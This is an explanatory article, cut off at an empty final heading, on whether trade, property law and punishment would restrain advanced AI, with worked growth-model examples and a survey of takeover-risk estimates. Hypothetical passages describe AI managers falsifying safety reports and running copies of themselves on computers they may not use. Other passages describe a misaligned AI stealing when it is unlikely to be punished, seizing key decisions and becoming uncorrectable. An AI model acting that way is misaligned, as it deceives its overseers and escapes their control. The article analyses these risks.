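# Whether economic incentives would constrain advanced AI, and how far that depends on stable institutions

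## The question and the terms it uses

Whether economic incentives would constrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a question in economics and AI safety about a future in which machines do most or all of the work. The gains from trade, the value of a good reputation and the penalties for theft restrain people and firms today. Some economists and legal writers think the same forces would keep very capable machines peaceful and leave people well off. Critics reply that those forces work only inside a stable legal and political order, which the arrival of such machines could break.

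Suppose a retired teacher owns shares in a fund that holds a small piece of every company. Machines do all the work in those companies, including designing products, running factories, building more machines and making most management decisions. No employer would pay the teacher to work, but the fund pays growing dividends every quarter. Economists call such a person a rentier, someone who lives on income from property rather than work. What makes the machines, or whoever directs them, keep paying? The teacher cannot go on strike. The money paid for the shares was spent on factories long ago, and those factories would run just as well if the dividends stopped.

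Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, mostly take ownership as settled and ask how it would be distributed. They argue that if machines become able to replace all labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. They make no claim about when this will happen. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Dos Capital*, grants that the conclusion follows but lists the mostly unstated assumptions it needs: that humans keep most of the capital, that they can still make sensible decisions about it, and that everyone respects private property indefinitely, at any scale. The same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, comparing reliance on legal title to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea.

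### Labour, capital and growth models

A growth model is a set of equations relating an economy's output to its labour, capital and technology over time. Labour is human work. Capital is everything productive besides labour, including the computers that run AI and, in Trammell and Patel's example, the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. The core of the model is a production function, Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. A second equation describes saving, which turns part of this year's output into next year's machines. The modeller sets some quantities in advance, such as the size of the population or the pace at which AI improves, and uses the equations to calculate the rest, including wages and the growth rate. Theft and civil war cannot happen in the model unless the equations include them, however rich or unequal the economy becomes.

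In a competitive market, wages follow the value of what the last worker adds. Suppose a bakery makes 200 loaves a day with two bakers, 260 with three and 280 with four, and each loaf brings in two dollars after the cost of flour. The third baker adds 120 dollars a day and the fourth only 40, so at a going wage of 100 dollars the owner hires three. None of the three can get more than 120 dollars, because they are interchangeable and losing any one of them would cost the owner that amount. The owner can't pay much less than the going wage either, because a rival bakery would offer more. If the owner adjusts hours instead of whole workers, the wage exactly equals the last hour's contribution, which economists call the marginal product of labour. The income from a machine is determined the same way, and neither income depends on need or effort.

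How machines affect the marginal product of labour depends on whether they complement workers or replace them. Hammers and hands are complements, since a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, but hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. On the standard account, which Trammell and Patel defend, accumulating capital has tended to raise wages because capital complements labour in this way. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Economists usually measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly how easily producers swap one input for the other when relative prices change. They call the inputs gross complements if the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one.

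In their review of the growth literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) use the extreme case of perfect substitutes to show what changes when machines replace workers. Output is then Y = AK + BL, where K machines each produce A and L workers each produce B. The labour share, the fraction of output that goes to workers, is BL/(AK + BL). If workers and machines each produce 100 units in total, the labour share is one half. If the machines then multiply until they produce 9,900 units, it falls to one per cent, but nobody has become poorer because each worker still earns B.

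Real jobs mix the two cases. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, treats the economy as many tasks. A machine can fully replace a person within a task, but the two remain complements across tasks. Anthropic's companion page, *What will our economic future look like?*, uses a nurse as an example. AI may record a patient's vital signs or order the ward's supplies, but it cannot bathe the patient. As the first kind of work gets cheaper, the second becomes the scarce part, and pay shifts towards it. In the paper's extreme scenario for 2030, wages in office and professional work are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other work are 34 per cent higher. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds a similar split. The pay of people who compete directly with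 AI, such as translators and customer-service staff, falls with the price of AI, while the pay of people whose work complements it rises faster than the economy grows. The second group has an advantage only while some necessary work remains that machines cannot do, and in the teacher's economy no such work remains.

### Institutions and property rights

Institutions are the rules of a society, such as property, contract and voting, together with whatever enforces them. The definition includes enforcement because a constitution that nobody upholds is only a document. A property right is an enforced claim to use a thing, exclude others from it and keep its income. The teacher's shares are a claim to income. As Jan Kulveit (2026) points out in *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, property is often a row in a database run by a state or a corporation. Enforcing the claim recorded there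 depends on the state's monopoly on violence, its ability to notice violations and its willingness to act on them.

If directors divert the dividend, shareholders sue. A court orders payment, and if the company ignores the order, officers seize its assets. Each step requires someone able and willing to act against whoever holds the wealth. Courts and police do this where the state is stronger than anyone who might defy it.

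Custom and mutual interest can also enforce a claim. A trader who cheats may find that nobody will deal with them again, and two parties who expect to trade for years may honour each bargain because they would lose later ones by breaking it. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, points to a large body of economic research on cooperation that held up without a state to enforce it. Custom works only if the cheat has something to lose from being shunned, which is far from certain for an AI that could provide for itself.

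An owner can also lose property when the courts work properly. Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent or full payment, and a legislature can do it by changing the law as effectively as an army can by force. Growth models usually include neither these institutions nor the risk of expropriation, and critics say the models therefore assume the stability they would need to show. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their framework omits forces including catastrophic risks and political economy, and that either of these could matter in any of their scenarios.

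### Misaligned AI and superintelligence

A misaligned AI is one pursuing goals that its makers or users do not want. Some writers use a stricter standard, including Growiec and Prettner (2026), who in *The Economics of p(doom)* define alignment as an AI's goals being compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. An AI that faithfully helps its owner defraud the public meets the first standard but not the second. A superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. An AI's capability and its goals are separate, and both affect whether incentives would constrain it.

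Thompson shows how with a small game. An AI that doesn't care about human welfare wants to make as many paperclips as it can. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Its payoff is S if it steals and goes unpunished, E if it trades, and −P if it steals and people take the zinc back and punish it. Theft without punishment is best for the AI and theft with punishment is worst, so S > E > −P. If the AI expects punishment, it buys the zinc. That expectation is reasonable only if punishing the AI would leave people better off than accepting the loss.

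The game treats punishment as certain or absent. If it instead follows theft with probability p, the AI trades as long as E > (1 − p)S − pP. With a gain of 10 from successful theft, 6 from trade and a loss of 10 from punishment, it trades whenever the chance of punishment exceeds one in five, even though it remains indifferent to people. A more capable AI that can hide a theft, or overpower whoever comes to reclaim the zinc, pushes p towards zero. Once p falls below one in five in this example, theft is more profitable than trade. Much of the dispute over incentives is about whether anything else would then stop such an AI from stealing.

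### Three claims that are easy to run together

Optimistic accounts of an automated economy tend to claim that output will grow fast, that people will keep a share of it, and that AI systems will follow the rules. But output could grow fast without people keeping a share of it, and people could keep a share even if AI systems broke the rules.

Suppose the teacher lives in a country whose output doubles every five years. In one version of the example, the law lets AI systems own property. They buy each new generation of machines with their own earnings, while the teacher's fund keeps only the old factories. Output grows rapidly and the human share of it falls towards zero, although nobody has stolen anything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models this possibility formally, with AI itself owning a fraction of the physical capital. In another version, dividends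 rise in step with output, so people keep their share, but the AI managers falsify safety reports and run copies of themselves on computers they have no right to use. They pay the teacher because a lawsuit this year would be a nuisance, so that income is safe only while a lawsuit would be more trouble than paying.

The first version also shows that law-abiding machines do not guarantee anyone a living, because property rules protect only people who have property. By Trammell and Patel's figures, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. Perfect respect for ownership would secure these people an income only if combined with another rule, such as a tax and a transfer.

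"Share" can mislead, because a smaller fraction of a larger total may be more money. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. But workers do not always gain. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and by 2030 output is about a third higher than it would have been without AI, while the labour share drops from 60 to 45 per cent. Workers as a group receive about 20 trillion dollars either way, whether as 45 per cent of 44.4 trillion with AI or 60 per cent of 33.5 trillion without it. Practically all of the extra output goes to owners of capital.

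One common argument that growth will lead to shared income is that sharing it would be affordable. The economics blog post *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) argues that if AI brings growth of 5, 10 or 15 per cent a year, compensating displaced workers becomes a surprisingly modest problem. This seems right as a point about budgets, but it shows only that somebody could pay at little cost to themselves, not who would make them pay. Mowshowitz agrees that a very small tax would be enough, provided people remain in control and can enforce it.

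### AI systems and AI companies

Incentives might constrain the AI systems themselves or the companies that build them, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other. A company's customers can leave, its investors can sell and its managers can go to prison. The penalties Thompson imagines for an AI are caps on its electricity and computing power, loss of internet access and forfeiture of a bond posted for good behaviour. They can deter only an AI that wants these resources and expects that somebody could take them away.

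Either constraint can fail while the other holds. A company might lose control of its AI while obeying every law, or use an AI it fully controls to cheat. The two constraints can also conflict. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition will push firms to hand decisions over to AI, because a firm that waits for human approval loses ground to rivals that do not. If they are right, the market pressure that keeps a company from overcharging also weakens its control over its AI.

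The answer affects how dangerous advanced AI is. Thompson calls the formula "power + misalignment = doom" incomplete. If that is right, people could live alongside an AI whose goals are somewhat wrong, much as they live alongside selfish firms and rulers. Growiec and Prettner hold that alignment is necessary because people will be unable to interfere once AI has taken over the key decisions. If they are right, nearly everything depends on getting an AI's goals right before then.

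## What growth models with machine intelligence show

Economists modelled economies run by machines well before the current generation of AI. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a working paper by Robin Hanson that later writers date to 2001, takes a standard growth model and adds machines that can do any human job. The equations are simple enough to work through by hand, and later economists have built on them. Hanson also briefly states what people's income would depend on once machines did most of the work.

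### Hanson's model

The production function is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education and training. Each exponent gives the strength of an input's effect. With α = 0.25, for example, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about a quarter of one per cent. The inputs multiply one another, so more computers make each worker more productive. The wage is the marginal product of labour, αY/L, and it rises with output per worker. Hanson makes the three exponents add up to less than one, which means that doubling every input less than doubles output. This keeps the growth estimates conservative.

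Hanson includes machine intelligence in labour, writing L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines that can do the same work. The machines in U replace workers, while those counted in M complement them.

Machine workers are available from the start in this model, but at first nobody buys them because they cost too much. An investor who buys one at price P gives up the interest on that money, and the machine loses value as newer ones get cheaper, so waiting may be more profitable. If I is the interest rate and d is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall, the machine must earn (I + d)P a year to be worth buying.

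Suppose interest is 5 per cent, computer prices halve every two years, and a machine that can replace an office worker costs 200,000 dollars. The machine's price falls at a continuous rate of about 34.7 per cent a year, so owning it costs about 79,000 dollars a year in interest and lost value. If an office worker earns 50,000 dollars a year, the firm keeps its staff. About sixteen months later, the machine's price has dropped to 126,000 dollars and its yearly cost to 50,000, and the firm starts buying. From then on, wages fall with the price of machines. If interest rates stay constant, the same work pays 25,000 dollars two years later and 12,500 two years after that. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive if machines need less.

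In this model, wages rise while machines are too expensive to use as workers and start to fall once the price is low enough, even without any new invention. The model therefore fits two centuries of rising wages and also predicts a later collapse.

### From 4.3 to 45 per cent a year

When growth is steady, Hanson's equations reduce to one formula:

growth rate = (a + α̃h + γ̃d) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, h is population growth and d is again the rate at which computer prices fall. The symbols α̃ and γ̃ are the weights of human labour and of computers in production. Before machine workers arrive, they equal α and γ. Afterwards computers do the work that people did, so α̃ falls to zero and γ̃ becomes α + γ.

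Hanson uses α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with population growing 1.5 per cent a year, technology improving 1 per cent a year and computer prices halving every two years. Without machine intelligence the formula gives

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.3466) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.0207 / 0.48 = 4.3 per cent,

and with it

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.3466) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.1036 / 0.23 = 45 per cent.

Output used to double every 16 years and now doubles every 18 months. (These are continuous rates. Growth of 45 per cent, compounded continuously, makes the economy about 57 per cent larger after a year.)

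The numerator grows fivefold because cheaper computers now lower the cost of all labour, not only of a few tools. The denominator roughly halves because an economy can build machine workers out of its own output, and those workers then produce more output, whereas people have children at their own pace however rich the economy is.

The 45 per cent estimate depends heavily on the inputs. If computer prices halved only every ten years, the same formula would give about 12 per cent. If customers insisted on human service in some jobs, so that α̃ fell to 0.05 instead of zero, output would double every 27 months and wages would rise with the economy. Raising all three exponents by a fifth, while lowering technology growth to keep the starting rate the same, raises the estimate and cuts the doubling time to less than six months. In Hanson's example of a version where machines take over one kind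 of job after another, they go from 25 to 75 per cent of job types in four years.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach a similar result in a different way. They assume no technological progress and estimate that the hardware to match one human brain costs about 15,000 dollars. If software could use that hardware as efficiently as the brain does, an economy that saved a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year by building more machine workers. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. They concede that theories that treat institutions as a deeper cause of growth than the number of workers deserve some weight. If those theories are right, an economy with plenty of machine workers could still grow slowly if its institutions were failing.

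### Who receives the income

Institutions come into Hanson's model at two points, the first of which is investment. Investors pay for a machine worker before it has done any work, so they must be able to collect from its wages later. Hanson mentions that investors could own the machines, or that autonomous machines could borrow the cost of their construction and pay it back. Either way, someone has to enforce the investors' claim against the machine or whoever controls it, and the model assumes that this happens.

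Hanson's equations have no term for default, but one is easy to add. If investors expected a 10 per cent chance each year of losing their machines, they would buy machines only if the wage covered (I + 0.10 + d)P. In the office example, the machine would become worth buying about eight months later. The long-run growth rate would still be 45 per cent, as long as the risk stayed constant and seized machines kept working, because a seized machine produces just as much for its new owner. High growth in a model like this is therefore not evidence that property is safe.

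Second, as wages fall, people have to live mainly on what they own. Hanson writes that income per person could still rise rapidly "if humans retain a constant fraction of capital". The equations do not ensure that they will, and Kulveit criticizes such models largely for assumptions of this kind.

Hanson's growth rates can be used to calculate how quickly the human share in the earlier example would shrink without any theft. Suppose people own everything at the start, but their wealth keeps growing at the old 4.3 per cent while total wealth grows at 45 per cent. After t years their share is e^((0.043 − 0.45)t), which is 67 per cent after one year, 13 per cent after five and about 1.7 per cent after ten. After ten years people are 54 per cent richer than at the start, but total wealth is 90 times larger.

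Ordinary spending could produce this result. If capital returned 50 per cent a year, the owner of a 100,000-dollar fund could spend 45,700 dollars in a year and the fund would still grow by 4.3 per cent. Anyone used to today's returns would consider that prudent. But machines that owned themselves, or a few people who lived frugally, could reinvest nearly all their returns.

Whether a share of 1.7 per cent is a problem depends on things outside the model. It would buy a comfortable life if food, land and energy stayed affordable. But whoever held the other 98.3 per cent could outbid people for anything scarce, and could probably outspend them on lawyers, lobbying or weapons.

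### What happens to wages

In Hanson's simplest model, machines can do every job equally well. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones instead modelled AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over tasks gradually. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the main finding of the 2017 work was that a few essential tasks that are hard to automate can hold back growth even when machines do nearly everything else, which economists call a Baumol effect.

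In one version of Trammell and Korinek's model, tasks are hard to substitute for one another and machines are so plentiful that they are never the bottleneck. Output is then L/(1 − b)², where L is labor and b is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Raising b from one half to three quarters multiplies both output and wages by four, because the same workers concentrate on half as many tasks. When b reaches one, people and machines become perfect substitutes, and the wage in this example falls back to where it was before any automation. Trammell and Korinek also describe a study by Korinek and Suh that finds the same pattern, in which wages rise and then drop to a low level. They accept the rise as robust but think that the size of the fall cannot be estimated from current data.

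They are more confident about labour's share of income. If machines can replace workers throughout production, the share goes to zero in nearly every case they review. What happens to the wage itself depends on details:

- If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, and nothing else is scarce, wages rise rapidly, because even a small complementarity with an enormous stock of machines is valuable.
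- If machines are perfect substitutes and technology improves only the machines, wages stagnate.
- If machines are perfect substitutes and production also needs a fixed resource such as land, wages can fall to zero. More machines crowd onto the same land, and each extra worker, human or machine, adds less.

Better robots can also hurt workers by drawing investment away from the equipment that people use. Fixed natural resources do less to slow growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automation would still raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold if natural resources took 5 per cent of income. Governments could not easily avoid these outcomes by steering technology towards tools that help workers, because as long as someone can build a machine that does all human work at some price, rising wages will eventually make it profitable to build.

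Pascual Restrepo's *We Won’t be Missed* (2025) gives a more definite answer by measuring work in units of computing. The paper assumes that computers can eventually do every job, given enough processing power, and that the supply of processing power grows without limit. It distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which need not.

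Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work. People may still do some of it alongside them, but a fixed number of people cannot supply the increasing amount that the economy needs. Wages converge to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. If software needs 12 dollars' worth of computing to do an hour of an accountant's work, no employer will pay the accountant more than 12 dollars an hour. Employers will not pay much less, because hiring the accountant frees computing for other uses. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise firms would automate that work too.

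Output grows with the supply of computing while wages stop growing, so labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, compared with about 8 × 10^27 for eight billion human brains at the top of Restrepo's range for the brain. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain, and that this capacity doubles about every ten months. At that pace, there would be capacity for as many virtual researchers as people in about eight years.

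A falling share of income need not make workers poorer. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before, because a group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If markets are efficient, they must already earn at least that much outside the zone. This holds for workers as a group, so some could still lose. The argument also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, as Restrepo acknowledges. If farming needs land, people in the zone have to outbid the machine economy for their fields. They also need someone to stop outsiders from taking the fields.

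Restrepo's examples of likely bottleneck work include decision-making, policing and national security, all of which are eventually automated under the theorem. Judicial work is among the examples of work that people might keep. A human judge could then rule that the retired teacher's fund must pay its dividend, but machines would have to enforce the ruling. The model treats those machines as computing power with no interests of their own, so it cannot be used to study whether they would obey the judge.

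Wages could also change abruptly on the way to that point. They adjust smoothly if processing power is the limiting factor, but if software is, an entire occupation can lose its wage premium as soon as a program can do its work, while workers whose tasks are still out of reach temporarily earn more. Restrepo suggests a universal income or public ownership of computing to share the gains, but does not model who would adopt such a policy.

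### Inequality among owners

Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal incomes would become. It is zero if everyone has the same income and one if a single person has all of it. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If wages disappeared and everybody held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now.

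But people hold different assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. The richest tenth own 93 per cent of publicly traded shares. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private and open only to large investors. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini would settle at around 0.95 even if everyone from then on saved the same fraction, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

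In practice people save at different rates, and high returns widen the resulting gap in wealth. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90 per cent of its returns while the other reinvests 50 per cent. After twenty years, the first family is about one and a half times as rich as the second if the return is 5 per cent, and about 55 times as rich if it is 50 per cent. In the past, more saving by the rich limited the gap by lowering the return on capital and raising wages. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation removes this correction. Poor countries catch up mainly by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, and full automation removes that route too.

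The proposed heavy tax on capital would be difficult to collect. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so the investor puts all new money into the other. At a return of 5 per cent, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this would take no more than a year. Governments would have to coordinate, and the country that attracted the most capital might become strong enough to threaten the rest.

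Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive without valuable human labour, but they warn against assuming that it will by default. As Mowshowitz pointed out, their forecast assumes that property will continue to be respected. It also assumes that old fortunes will keep pace with new ones, which other writers dispute.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

None of these models includes a chance that everyone dies. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, adds one and asks how much of it would be worth accepting for the sake of growth. In the simplest version, using advanced AI for another year raises consumption by a rate g and brings a probability δ of human extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

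δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about 10 million dollars, or 250,000 dollars for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about 40,000 dollars, so v is about six.

Jones takes g to be 10 per cent, so the cutoff is 10 divided by 6, or a risk of about 1.7 per cent a year. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, people should stop using the AI at once. If it is 1 per cent, they should use it until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

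How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which translates consumption into wellbeing. Its parameter γ, unrelated to Hanson's, sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit, but when γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
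|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

*Results from Jones for growth of 10 per cent and an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year.*

With log utility, it is worth taking a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls to about one in 25. Even infinite consumption would not raise it much, because people in rich countries are already fairly close to the ceiling on utility. However, Jones finds that much larger risks could be acceptable if AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives, because the gain would then be in years of life, just as the loss is.

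Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same value of 10 million dollars per life to estimate how much spending on prevention is justified. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the spending works, this could justify about 5 per cent of GDP a year for two decades. In most scenarios in the full model, at least 1 per cent is justified, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

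The probabilities in both papers come from outside the models. Jones describes the 1 and 2 per cent in the first paper as "completely made up", and the second relies on what experts believe about the danger. The AI in these calculations has no goals and makes no choices. If fear of punishment kept a misaligned AI within the law and cut the yearly risk from 2 per cent to 1, the optimal choice with log utility would change from stopping immediately to continuing for forty years. Jones's model can be used to value such restraint, but finding out whether it exists requires a model of what the AI stands to gain or lose, such as Thompson's.

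### Scenarios in which AI takes over

Growiec and Prettner come closer to describing how a catastrophe would happen. They break the probability of doom, by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, into four steps:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ the chance that its goals are misaligned, and p₄ the chance that an AI whose goals are good at first cannot be corrected when they later turn out to be wrong. If all four probabilities are one half, the result is 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner say that nobody has asked experts to estimate these four probabilities, so they offer their own rough guesses that fit well-known overall estimates, which range from below 0.01 per cent to above 95 per cent.

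They then ask how much risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for growth of 30 per cent a year. In their preferred case, with future wellbeing discounted at 3 per cent a year and γ = 1.5, the planner would accept a risk of 0.28 per cent. With log utility, the planner would accept 45 per cent.

The low figure depends heavily on the value the model assigns to life. The published results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. Using Jones's value in the same formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. Many experts' estimates of the risk are at least that large, so the argument for caution still holds, but γ alone does not imply that almost no risk is tolerable.

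Growiec and Prettner also disagree with Hanson about what fast growth requires. In Hanson's model, the economy can grow at 45 per cent while people still own the machines and, presumably, direct them. Growiec and Prettner count management, politics and military command among the tasks that production depends on. As long as people perform these tasks, their speed limits how fast the economy can grow, so a growth explosion happens only if AI takes over those decisions. If that is right, the wealth expected to make everyone comfortable arrives only after people have given up the means of enforcing their claims to it.

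In the model, human extinction follows from a misaligned AI's goal once the AI is in charge. The AI maximises its own consumption of some good, such as paperclips, and can use all of the economy's output to make that good or build more machines. People receive nothing because their consumption adds nothing to the goal. But the budget already gives the AI everything. No one else owns any resources, no court can fine the AI, and no rival AI can gain by siding with its victims. The equations leave out how the AI gained this control, so any theft involved is covered only by the guessed value of p₂.

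The effect of incentives on such an AI could be represented by one more number, q, the probability that a misaligned AI with this much power would harm people rather than leave them alone. Growiec and Prettner's formula in effect sets q to one. If q were one half, the 19 per cent would fall to about 9, and it might fall much further if people had lasting leverage over the AI. The growth models cannot be used to estimate q, because none of them includes an AI that chooses between trading with people and taking what they have.

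| Model | What it derives | What it assumes about ownership | What it assumes about enforcement and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Growth of 45% a year; wages that fall with computer prices | People gain if they keep a fixed fraction of capital | Investors can collect from machines' wages; no conflict |
| Trammell and Korinek, including the Aghion, Jones and Jones model | Growth, wages and labour's share under different kinds of automation | Capital earns its marginal product, whoever owns it | Markets work as usual; extinction risk comes up only in the conclusion |
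| Restrepo | Wages tied to the cost of computing; labour's share going to zero | Owners of computing receive most income; who they are is left open | Markets stay competitive; machines take over policing and defence |
| Trammell and Patel | Growing inequality among owners | The rich and their heirs keep their capital | Property claims hold; capital flight and threats between countries are discussed, not modelled |
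| Jones on acceptable risk and Jones on prevention | How much risk growth justifies; how much to spend on safety | Consumption is an average per person | The probability of catastrophe comes from outside |
| Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk; extinction once a misaligned AI is in control | After a takeover, the AI controls all output | Takeover and misalignment are guessed probabilities; no law, rivals or resistance afterwards |

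## The case that AIs would respect property to protect their own

Hanson's growth model leaves open who would enforce people's claims once machines did the work, but in other writings since 2009 he has argued that the machines themselves would. They would need law and contracts to deal with one another, and robbing people would weaken the system that protected their own property. In Thompson's game, an AI buys zinc because people would punish it for stealing. Hanson's argument doesn't require people to have that power, because he expects the other machines to deter theft.

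### Law before values

Hanson wrote *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, after a workshop where some two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had missed something more important. If you had to leave your country and choose another, you would want people you liked, low prices, demand for your skills and protection from theft and violence. You probably wouldn't consult a survey of the inhabitants' beliefs. If you were retiring, you could ignore the demand for your skills, but you would still need the protection.

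Hanson would choose robots by the same standard. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, he would want them to be able and law-abiding trading partners. Later, when people have little left to sell, he would care most that robots respect property rights. He expects humanity to have a long and prosperous retirement if robots use "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people. Even a modest income would buy a lot in such a rich economy.

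That condition matters a great deal. If the same courts hear disputes between robots and disputes between robots and people, a ruling that strips the retired teacher of her shares sets a precedent that one robot could use against another. The ruling sets no such precedent if robots keep separate courts for people. Hanson also says that natives of a country with many newcomers could worry that the newcomers might vote to overturn the law or be unhappy enough to revolt.

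*Chalmers Reply #2*, a later post on the same blog about the philosopher David Chalmers's work on superhuman AI, explains why machines would keep to a shared law. In it, Hanson recommends strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, which let an older generation save for its later years and pay a younger one to preserve old loyalties. If courts enforced these contracts for everybody, the contracts would become part of ordinary legal practice, and later generations would hesitate to break them for fear that contracts in general would unravel. Hanson admits that this might not work in every scenario. But he thinks far stricter controls would be needed even to attempt Chalmers's ideal of AI with provably benign values, whose successors would provably share them.

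Hanson also objects to such controls on political grounds. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, an article by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he treats the danger from AI as a conflict between generations. He argues that human power has grown at an accelerating rate, and that values have changed faster when power grew faster. Older people therefore spend more of their lives alongside stronger descendants whose values they dislike, and AI would be another case of this. As Hanson reads them, Muehlhauser and Salamon want to slow progress until someone can build descendants with stable, desirable goals. He calls people who would do this "value totalitarians" because they would give up growth to control what their descendants value. Either every team would have to cooperate, or the first to succeed would have to stop all the others. Hanson distrusts that much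 power but concedes that the option deserves consideration.

One reader replied that human generations have disagreed about things like which god to worship, but never about whether to turn the Earth and its occupants into computers. Hanson could answer that shared law is useful precisely when values differ, because it lets a machine that wants computers buy the materials. That answer works only as long as the machine loses less by buying the materials than by taking them.

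In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay in Quillette, Hanson argues that the most likely future looks like "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs and the best AI in each area has competitors of similar ability. According to a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes with approval, an AI's makers and their customers bear most of the losses when its values turn out to be wrong, so both have good reason to test and monitor it. This argument is about companies, not the AIs themselves, and it is weakest for the worst accidents, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, while an AI that escaped its control could do many times that much damage to people who were never its customers.

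### Human owners in *The Age of Em*

Hanson describes an economy of this kind at length in *The Age of Em* (2016). Ems are computer emulations of particular human brains and can do the same work as the originals. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, the economy doubles roughly every month, and the whole era may last only a year or two in calendar time. Humans live far from the em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments. They originally owned everything the em economy grew from, so they could stay rich as a group.

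In the book's chapter on humans, Hanson calls a safe retirement for them "a reasonable hope", though he does not promise it. He warns that a collapse or a big revolution could kill both people and retired ems. He compares the position of humans with that of retirees today. Killing today's retirees and taking their savings would threaten the legal and financial system on which everyone relies, and many workers have retired friends or relatives. The comparison is imperfect because workers expect to retire one day, whereas ems don't expect to become human. But ems also retire, to a much slower speed, and would then be vulnerable in similar ways.

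The economist Bryan Caplan was unconvinced. In a 2016 exchange with Hanson on Econlib, he pointed out that small risks add up when generations pass quickly. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over one human year would be around 40 per cent. (This implies about a hundred em generations a year, since 1 − 0.995^102 is 0.40.) Hanson replied that a reasonable hope is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would come after the em era.

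Caplan calculates the total risk as if every generation were equally likely to steal. If honouring old contracts became so habitual that the risk halved with each generation, the total would stay below 1 per cent however many generations passed. Hanson's case for entrenching contracts early effectively relies on something like this, but neither he nor Caplan offers evidence about how the risk would change over time.

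### Property as a focal point

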